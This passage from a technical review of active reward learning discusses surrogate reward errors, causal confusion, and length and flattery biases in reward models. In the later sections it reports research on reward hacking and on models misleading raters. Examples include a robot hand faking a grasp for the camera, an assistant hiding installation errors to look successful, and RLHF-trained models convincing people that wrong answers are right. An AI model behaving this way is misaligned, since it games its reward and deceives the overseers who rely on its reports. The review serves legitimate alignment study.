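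Part of this improvement came from having more labels, since the best version trained each surrogate on the data from all rounds. But versions that used only the latest 1,000 prompts, the same number as in the first round, also avoided the collapse. So labels on the policy's recent behaviour were more useful than the same number of labels on the initial policy's behaviour.

The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every version. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the initial policy and train it on the improved surrogate. When each round continued from the previous policy, an early failure was hard to undo even if new labels had corrected the surrogate, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then the policy's outputs had become less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to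 learn from.

These experiments used a policy with only 410 million parameters and a gold model instead of human judges. Frequent updates do not guarantee stability, since Asghari and colleagues still had to prevent training from collapsing.

### Whether active queries repair the errors that matter

Suppose the surrogate for the 1,000 grasps overrates 20 bad ones instead of one, giving them different scores between 1 and 2. The policy chooses the grasp with the highest score, a person rates it, and the rating corrects the surrogate's score for that grasp. The policy then chooses the next overrated grasp. Each label seems only to move the error to another grasp, but after 20 labels no overrated grasps are left and the policy chooses a good one. Rating grasps in random order would take about 950 labels on average to find all 20.

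Labels on behaviour that the policy is about to adopt are also far more useful than labels on typical behaviour when every score contains some error. In the example with 100 answers, suppose a person can determine the exact true reward of ten. If these are the ten with the highest scores, the best of them has a true reward of about 2.4, close to the 2.5 that a perfect surrogate would achieve. If the ten are picked at random, the final choice has a true reward of only about 1.9, even if the algorithm halves the other scores to allow for their expected error.

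Both examples assume that a label corrects one score and leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, training on a new label changes many predictions. It may correct many similar errors, which is how a few labels can be enough. It may also raise the score of something else that is bad. A language model can write far more overrated answers than anyone could label, so querying then works only if the surrogate generalises correctly from each correction.

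In both examples, the person judged whatever had the highest score, regardless of uncertainty. An acquisition function that chose questions by ensemble disagreement would miss errors that the whole ensemble shares. Khattar and colleagues counted similar errors in their robot experiments. When they allowed only actions that the scorer predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter based on the scorer's predictions could have removed these actions.

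Penalising behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees can make the problem worse. Disagreement is also a reason to ask the person about that behaviour, but if the policy avoids it and the queries come only from the policy's own behaviour, the person never sees it and the surrogate cannot learn whether it was good. A system can use both remedies by generating some behaviour for queries without the penalty and keeping the penalised scores for training the policy.

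Direct evidence on active querying and overoptimisation is scarce. Wolf and colleagues showed the value of fresh labels but did not choose among possible queries. Asghari and colleagues did, but they reported win rates by the number of labels, without showing how the true reward changed with distance from the initial policy. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive querying to future work, though it could help appreciably in the simplest case of their model, with one prompt and no mistakes in the judgements. Their construction uses 10,000 comparisons to rank 141 responses completely, and the best of these is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A knockout tournament, which chooses each comparison based on earlier results, could use the same number of comparisons to find the best of 10,001 responses, which is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

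Melikidze and colleagues warn that stronger reward models may increase the risk of overoptimisation. Developers might, for example, trust a better surrogate more and optimise harder against it. They can guard against this by reserving some queries for behaviour drawn at random from the current policy. If the answers are ratings, subtracting the average rating from the surrogate's average prediction estimates how much the surrogate now overrates the policy. Queries chosen for their uncertainty cannot provide this estimate without a correction, because they are not a representative sample of the policy's behaviour.

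## When the surrogate learns the wrong thing from correct answers

A surrogate can score behaviour wrongly even if every label it was trained on is correct. The third premise of active reward learning is that the surrogate generalises correctly from few labels. Fitting those labels does not guarantee this, because many reward functions fit them equally well.

### Why many rewards fit the same answers

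A linear surrogate multiplies each feature of a behaviour by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its prediction for a comparison depends only on w · d, where w is the list of weights and d is the difference between the two behaviours' features. If v is a list of numbers with v · d = 0 for every compared pair, the weights w + v predict the same answers to those comparisons as w. More comparisons can distinguish w + v from w only if they include a pair for which v · d is not zero.

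In the box task, suppose every good grasp the person judged combined a firm grip with pressure from the thumb, and every bad grasp had neither. In these grasps, each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on grip and thumb pressure all give the good grasps a reward of 2 and the bad ones 0. If the person cares only about the grip, (2, 0) is right. But training usually penalizes large weights, and the sums of squared weights are 4, 2 and 4, so training selects (1, 1), which puts half the total weight on thumb pressure. A policy that presses three times as hard with the thumb and never grips the box then scores 3, more than a good grasp.

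Researchers call such mistakes causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for those in reward learning. A policy can make a similar mistake even when trained on the correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### High test accuracy and a failing policy

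In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested surrogates on three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by a trained policy, with the share of random actions ranging from none to all. A program compared every pair of attempts by the true reward, which gave 52,326 correct labels. A neural network learned from these comparisons, and a new policy then trained for a million steps on the network's predictions.

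| Task | Surrogate's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on true reward | Success of policy trained on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In all three tasks, the surrogate gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward. In feeding, the scores were 277 and 124. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimized the surrogate successfully, and the failure came from the surrogate.

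Most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts approached from the front, and the surrogate learned to reward moving the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the head, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of it and positive values behind it. The part of the true reward that depends on distance is −|x|. In front of the mouth, −|x| equals x, so a surrogate that rewards x ranks all those positions correctly. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true value is −20, but that surrogate gives +20.

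The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recorded attempts, high speeds were correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the surrogate gave speed a small positive weight. The policy got a large score from that weight by spinning the arm much faster than in any recorded attempt. Yet the surrogate had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm was not spinning.

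More comparisons raised success in feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326, but in scratching success rose only from 0% to 1.3%. Even the largest set covers only 324 attempts, so the data is less varied than the number of comparisons suggests.

A larger network did not reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger surrogate with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale. The larger surrogate was closer to the true reward on the labelled behaviour (0.21, compared with 0.23 for the smaller one) but further from it on the behaviour that policies learned (0.71, compared with 0.60).

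Improving the surrogate's inputs helped more. In reaching, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. Removing features did not fix feeding, because the spoon's position does affect the true reward and the surrogate had learned the wrong function of it. In scratching, the surrogate's input measurements were enough to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch, but performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added this information as a separate feature.

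A missing feature caused a different failure. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when trained with a surrogate that had full information, but only 4.0% of the time when the food was hidden from the surrogate. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

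### Training a new policy on a finished surrogate

A policy can succeed when trained together with a surrogate that would mislead any other policy. Ibarz and colleagues found this in some Atari games, and McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, later investigated when it happens. They trained a surrogate and a policy together, froze the surrogate, and used it to train a second, randomly initialized policy.

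The main experiment used the simulated running robot HalfCheetah and 2,000 comparisons of randomly selected clips. A program answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it made occasional random mistakes but had no consistent bias. The first policy trained for a total of one million to eight million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons. Longer training of the first policy improved its performance but made the second policy perform worse. Each setting included ten surrogates, with five new policies for each.

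McKinney and colleagues suggest that a first policy that improves quickly leaves the surrogate with too few examples of bad behaviour. With eight million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with one million they ranged from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad and has to improve through behaviour that is rare in the surrogate's training data. Tien and colleagues' results on the same robot fit this explanation. Their recordings ranged from random to expert behaviour, and with 52,326 comparisons the surrogate correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the one trained on the surrogate. But they also had far more labels than McKinney and colleagues, and the effect did not appear in a small grid world where McKinney and colleagues varied the amount of training.

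In another grid world, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The first policies seldom left the correct room, so few labels covered the other one. When the surrogate was a single network, some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. Every new policy did at least as well as the first ones when the surrogate was the average of five networks. A single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places with few labels, and averaging reduces such errors if they differ between networks.

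*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test with rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New policies trained on these rewards came close to the optimum in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and a pandemic. But a surrogate can pass a retraining test and still fail a longer one. In the blood-sugar simulation, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward.

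Whether this matters depends on what people want from the surrogate. If they need only a working first policy, they can discard the surrogate once they have one. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that provides only this has learned a policy rather than a reward. A developer who wants to reuse the surrogate with a stronger algorithm or a different robot needs it to work for behaviour that the first policy never produced.

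### Length and flattery in language reward models

Good answers are often longer because they contain more information. If people choose them for the information, their labels are correct, but a reward model trained on those labels can still learn to reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are preferred more often in preference datasets, which makes this mistake possible.

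*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them near the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. Each model compared wrong answers, averaging 184 words, with correct answers averaging 171 words and with wordier versions of the correct answers averaging 477. A reward model should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long, but none of the five did. The oldest model performed no better than chance when the correct answers were short but often chose them when they were long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and this training overcorrected it.

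To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues gave each reward model only questions on which it had ranked the right answer first, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The models favoured agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and one of the newer models did so in 58%.

They also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, h, before it calculates the reward. The difference between the average lists for long and short correct answers gives a direction p that represents length. With p scaled to length one, the correction is

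h′ = h − (p · h)p.

In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach did not work for flattery. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, because agreement overlaps with signals of a good answer in the models' internal representation.

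*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the same bias over many responses. For each prompt, it compares the average reward of 64 sampled responses that agree with the user with that of 64 that correct the user. The share of prompts where agreement had the higher average reward was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model, so the bias is not specific to one design.

Fixing one bias can shift the policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the features the policy is most likely to shift towards when a developer suppresses length. Suppressing length can also remove useful content. The paper cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

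People may share a reward model's preference for some feature, so the preference is not necessarily an error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates shared preferences from errors by changing one feature of a response, such as the amount of jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. It measures how often the reward model scores the changed version higher and how often the model's choice conflicts with the majority of human judges. Only the conflicts show that the surrogate has departed from what people prefer; if people themselves reward flattery, the fault is in the labels.

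### Errors that uncertainty never finds

Choosing queries actively can help with these problems if the surrogate is uncertain about which feature the reward depends on. If some members of an ensemble predict reward from the grip and others from the thumb, their disagreement will prompt a query about a grasp with only one of the two. A mistake that all the members share won't prompt a query, because it doesn't make them disagree.

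A surrogate can learn the wrong thing even when every answer is correct, as in this version of the earlier threshold example. The grip force can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. A grasp needs a force of at least 400 to hold the box, but a force above 950 crushes it. The surrogate has only a lower threshold, and scores a grasp by how far its force exceeds it.

The first query is about a force of 500, in the middle of the range, and the person accepts the grasp. Every remaining threshold is at or below 500, so all of them predict that the person would accept any stronger grasp. The person rejects the next grasp, at 250, and every later query falls between 250 and 500. About ten answers are enough to find the threshold of 400. All the answers are correct and the surrogate fits them perfectly, but it gives its highest score to a force of 1,000, which crushes the box.

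More queries of this kind would not reveal the mistake, because none of the remaining thresholds predicts a rejection above 950. A query at a random force has a 5% chance of revealing it, so a 95% chance would take 59 random queries. A single query about the highest-scoring grasp would reveal it. The surrogate would then need a different form, because no single threshold fits the person's answers.

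#### Labels that no longer represent the behaviour

Active selection also makes the labelled data a biased sample of the policy's behaviour. Suppose 90% of a policy's grasps are ordinary and the surrogate judges 98% of them correctly, while the other 10% are unusual and it judges 60% of those correctly. Its accuracy on the policy's behaviour is 94.2%. If active selection devotes 80% of the labels to unusual grasps, its accuracy on new labels chosen this way is only 67.6%. A developer who took this figure as the surrogate's general accuracy would greatly underestimate it. If selection instead avoided a group of grasps that the surrogate confidently misjudged, the developer would overestimate the surrogate's accuracy.

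The developer can correct the estimate by weighting each label according to how much the selection rule over- or under-represented its group. Here an ordinary grasp would get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and an unusual one 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which restores the 94.2%. Weighting cannot correct for behaviour that the rule never selects.

The mismatch can affect training as well as testing. A simple surrogate that cannot fit every label may become less accurate on common behaviour as it fits the difficult cases that make up most of its training set.

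#### Labels chosen for another model

Labels often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested whether those labels help a different model. They used three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, and had each classifier select training examples for itself and for the others. Training on the selected examples beat training on random ones in 60.9% of the reported comparisons when the classifier had selected the examples itself, but in only 37.5% when a different classifier had selected them.

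On one dataset of film reviews, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random examples, 67.0% with examples it had selected, and 65.1% with examples selected by a simpler classifier. But in a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text, actively selected examples consistently gave better results than random ones, even when a different model had selected them.

These models were classifiers, and the effect may differ in size for reward models. But active reward learning often involves the same change of model, for example when a developer reuses the labels to train a surrogate built on a newer language model. Melikidze and colleagues found that the best pairs for DPO can be the worst for a reward model, which also suggests that the usefulness of data depends on what is trained on it.

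*Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) proposes a remedy. A model trained on the actively selected labels predicts labels for further examples, a filter removes doubtful predictions, and a new model learns from the rest. The method can fail if the labelling model is much weaker than the new one and the filter is not strict enough. In reward learning, it would also pass on to the new model any confident errors that the filter missed.

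### Looking where the surrogate is confident

One way to find confident errors is to ask about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, regardless of uncertainty. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) includes this among its selection rules for problems such as molecular design, where a slow calculation replaces the human judge. The candidates are states the agent has recently visited.

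Asking about the current policy's behaviour does not always correct the surrogate. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues took ten new attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and continued training the surrogate and the policy. After 50 rounds of this, the surrogate still had a low test error and the policy still performed poorly, possibly because both continued from their earlier, mistaken versions. Wolf and colleagues had seen the same problem with policies.

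#### Synthesised behaviour

Daniel and colleagues limited their queries to attempts the robot had already made. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, remove this limit with a learned model of how the environment works. Their method, ReQueST, uses the model to construct hypothetical trajectories and asks the person to label them. It chooses each trajectory τ to maximise

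J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the query should be, p is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and λ sets how realistic it must be. The method takes turns with four versions of J. They favour trajectories with high uncertainty, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or little resemblance to the labelled data.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, near the goal, but later it had to start in the upper right, near the trap. The first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the surrogate wrongly predicted that going further in that direction was even better. The feeding robot made the same kind of mistake. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the far corner. A program standing in for the person labelled them as neutral,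 and the error disappeared.

ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any during reward learning, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels from ordinary behaviour failed 75% of the time. The comparison favours ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues designed the training environment so that ordinary behaviour would rarely reach the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse.

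In a stricter comparison, random queries used the same model of the environment. ReQueST still learned faster in the navigation task and in classifying handwritten digits, and did significantly better in a car-racing game. The most useful type of query varied by task. In racing, removing the low-reward queries hurt performance most, because cars rarely left the road in the other training data. In navigation, removing only the high-reward queries did not hurt performance, even though they had exposed the error in the far corner. The other three types could evidently correct that error too.

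The method depends on a good model of the environment, and unrealistic queries can be hard for people to judge. In the racing game, ReQueST worked best when it considered only trajectories the model predicted the car could follow. Programs answered all the queries in these experiments, so the results do not show how well people would judge hypothetical behaviour.

#### A search for wrongly scored answers

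Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for confident errors in language reward models. Their method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, which are the pairs on which it is most confidently right. Uncertainty sampling would skip these. REFORM then looks for a variant of each response that reverses the ranking:

1. A policy trained to write good responses proposes likely next words, and the algorithm picks words that lower the predicted reward. The aim is a good response with a low score.
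2. A policy trained on reversed preferences proposes words in the same way, and the algorithm picks those that raise the predicted reward. The aim is a bad response with a high score.
3. The algorithm keeps a variant only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the other response in the original pair.
4. It adds the variants to the training data with the ranking corrected, and trains a new reward model.

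Adding up to two variants for each selected pair made the training sets about 10% larger. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the reward models on responses with added wordiness, repetition, misspelled harmful words or capital letters. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although results were slightly worse for capital letters. On unaltered comparisons, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance.

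REFORM assumes that the first policy's responses are good and the second's are bad, so a mistake by either policy produces a wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang checked samples with two language models. They also suggest having people label the variants, which would make the search a form of active querying. They do not claim to find every failure, and the search does not show why the reward model made a particular mistake.

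#### A share of random queries

Random queries are simpler and need no guess about where the errors are, but they are much better at catching common errors than rare ones. If the surrogate is wrong about 5% of the behaviour being sampled, 100 random queries have a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing the error. If it is wrong about 0.1%, that chance is 90%. High-reward queries are better at finding a rare error that the policy is about to exploit.

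The source of the random queries matters as much as their number. McKinney and colleagues drew all their comparisons at random from the first policy's behaviour, and their surrogates failed to train new policies. If a developer plans to reuse the surrogate, some of the random queries should come from early policies, deliberately disturbed behaviour or other starting points. Tien and colleagues' results show that attempts covering a wide range of skill are not enough if almost all of them approach the mouth from the same side.

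## When the human's answers mislead

A simulated robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2017 won people's approval by moving between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The surrogate correctly predicted which clips people would choose. More comparisons from the same camera would have produced the same answers, and an ensemble fitted to them would have shown no disagreement. Labels on the policy's latest behaviour would not have helped either, because people would have judged it from the same angle. The white lines worked because they gave people information they had lacked, but someone first had to notice that the grasp was false.

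### Raters who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which the policy observes the full state of the world and the rater sees only part of it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares two behaviours by their expected reward under that belief. The rater is otherwise close to ideal, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A surrogate fitted to these choices in the usual way learns how good each behaviour looks to the rater.

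Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy and J_obs(π) the average reward that the rater would estimate. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

If a policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, and it also covers DPO.

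In one published example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can install normally or suppress the error messages. The following numbers are chosen here for illustration: a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one is worth −4, and the two are equally likely. Suppression reduces the value by 1 because it makes faults harder to trace. Installing normally is then worth 3 on average, and installing with suppression is worth 2.

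If the assistant suppresses errors and the installation fails, the log is empty, as it would be if the assistant had not tried. Not trying is worth 0 and a failure is worth −5, so a rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20% values the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. If the rater also believes success messages, suppression appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, and the surrogate ranks it above the normal installation. The surrogate would rank the two correctly only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 80% likely.

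Raters can also err by being too suspicious. A rater who assumes that a silent assistant has done nothing will favour long logs that prove the work was done, even if they would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing the past week and leaves no time to plan the next one.

An algorithm that knows what raters believe after each observation can correct for those beliefs. In four simulated versions of the software examples, the standard method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because some information is missing from the raters' answers. A success message looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two cases from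 the rater's choices. A reward function can therefore greatly overvalue suppression and still fit every answer.

In practice, nobody knows the raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, provided that the answers would determine the reward if the beliefs were known exactly. One alternative they mention is to mix cheap judgements made from a partial view with expensive ones made from a full view.

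### Approval without correctness

Raters with too little time can also miss things that are in plain sight. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning changes the quality of a model's answers and people's ability to judge them. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the model's answer and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could check the raters' verdicts before and after training.

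| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three rows. In the first, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the raters in the three rows, so a few gullible people cannot explain the change. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so laziness cannot explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its answers improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that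 the problem came from the gap between the reward and actual correctness.

The programming result is weaker evidence about learned surrogates, because its reward was a fixed rule that required a program to pass the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose the rule to imitate their raters, and it matched a rater's verdicts nearly as well as another rater did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). All the models had about seven billion parameters, and the raters gave only yes-or-no verdicts under strict time limits. Experts with more time might have done better, but active reward learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed from such people.

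Asking more people is a common remedy for unreliable answers, but it depends on most of them being right. For the first row, if three raters erred independently, with the same chance of approving each wrong answer, a majority vote would approve 37% of wrong answers before training, a little less than the 41% for one rater. After training, it would approve 72%, more than the 65% for one rater.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

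Many methods multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a reliability coefficient β. A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the better option. Developers often leave β at 1 without checking it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option, by a margin of 1. If β is 1, an answer in favour of A raises the probability that A is better to 73%. An algorithm that assumed β = 5 would raise it to 99.3%. If the answer was a mistake, the algorithm would then assign the truth a probability of less than 1%. Further answers could correct this, but an active learner would be unlikely to ask about the pair again because its estimated uncertainty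 would be so low.

One value of β may not fit all questions either. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time about short answers and 60% of the time about long ones, which take more effort to check. A model with a single error rate, fitted to equal numbers of both, would estimate the rater's accuracy at about 78%. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the expected information from any question is 0.23 bits under this model, but a question about short answers actually yields 0.71 bits and one about long answers 0.03. The algorithm would score the two questions equally, even though the first yields about 25 times as much information.

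β affects both which questions the algorithm asks and how it interprets the answers. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking people to answer as though they wanted a goal that the algorithm already knew. In a study with seven people, using the estimated values improved learning from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control interface was slippery, but made little difference for comparisons, which were easy. The estimates were especially helpful when the algorithm chose between the two kinds of query.

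#### Biases that more labels do not remove

A better value of β cannot correct every systematic mistake. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. *Human irrationality* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found that a wrong model of people's irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the distance they consider. An algorithm that models the person as a nearly rational planner infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

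Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how fast small errors in the model grow. In Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the worst case is bad: for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce more than half of the largest possible squared error in the reward. That construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If the probabilities of actions instead vary smoothly enough with the reward, then on average

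squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model,

where c measures the curvature of the log-probabilities. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Better models of people are therefore worth having even if they remain imperfect, although the theorem concerns demonstrations and not comparisons.

### Why near-ties make it worse

People's answers are noisiest when the options are almost equally good, and many selection rules favour such pairs. Suppose half of all pairs are near-ties, with a reward difference of 0.2, and the other half are clear, with a difference of 3. The table gives the share of answers that pick the worse option when β is 1. In the second row, the worse option always has a confident tone, and raters mistakenly add 0.5 to its reward because of it.

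| Raters | Near-ties | Clear pairs | Random pairs | Chosen pairs (90% near-ties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 45% | 5% | 25% | 41% |
| Biased by 0.5 | 57% | 8% | 33% | 52% |

When raters are biased, active selection turns a dataset in which two thirds of the labels are right into one in which most are wrong. The bias raises the error rate on clear pairs by only 3 percentage points, but it determines the majority label on near-ties, which active selection tends to choose.

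Random error on near-ties is less dangerous if the surrogate allows for it. But a surrogate that assumed a constant error rate of 10% would give each answer nine-to-one odds of being right, when the real odds for unbiased answers on a near-tie are about 55 to 45. The system would soon stop collecting answers, with close to half of these pairs in the wrong order. A majority vote would need about 270 answers to have a 95% chance of ordering one such pair correctly, whereas a clear pair needs only one.

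Bias is harder to repair, because more labels narrow the surrogate's uncertainty around the wrong value. For the near-tie in the second row, the true difference is 0.2, but a bias of −0.5 shifts the estimate towards −0.3. After 25 answers, a typical 95% range for the difference runs from about −1.1 to 0.5, which still includes the true value. After 400, it runs from about −0.5 to −0.1, which excludes it. The surrogate's uncertainty is now a quarter as large, so an algorithm that measured progress by uncertainty would record an improvement.

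Choosing questions by information gain helps avoid near-ties, but it too overvalues hard questions if the model of the rater assumes too little noise. Tests with a simulated rater cannot reveal this problem if the simulated rater follows the assumed model.

### One reward for people who disagree

Many datasets combine judgements from people who want different things. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that three well-known language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from a single person, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from different values, but a surrogate gives each answer only one score for everyone.

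Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find such answers better by 1 point and the other 20% find them worse by 10, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points more on average. But each user casts one vote per comparison, so 80% of the votes favour leaving the grant out, and the surrogate learns to score those answers higher. It would also fit the votes well, since 80% is the share it should predict.

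Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a surrogate fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. This rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result. The proof assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random. Active selection chooses pairs differently, which can change the ranking.

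The surrogate's ranking can depend on which pairs the raters compare, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. Suppose 50 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10 rank them C, A, B. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%. A gets 60% against B and 50% against C, an average of 55%. A surrogate trained on random pairs therefore puts B first. If a selection rule used A and B, where the vote is fairly close, for nearly all its questions, the surrogate would put A above B.

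Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, which shows where people or criteria conflict. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict although the data did not label it. Scoring answers cautiously when the range was wide also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A wide range only reveals a conflict, so someone still has to decide how much each side should count.

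### Choosing whom to ask

If raters differ in reliability, an algorithm can choose which rater to ask as well as which question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable rater is not always the best choice. Suppose the algorithm knows that A is better than B but not whether the difference is 0.5 or 2. A perfect rater picks A in both cases, so their answer provides no information about the difference. A rater with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2. Because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference, this rater's answer provides roughly 0.07 bits of information on it.

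The best decision can depend on how much more valuable one option is than another, as well as on their order. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a system recommends conferences to a student who values papers on applications at 8, papers on benchmarks at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory, so its papers are worth 6.6 on average. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper have the same order in both cases, so a perfect rater comparing them would give the same answers, and the system couldn't tell from those answers which conference to recommend.

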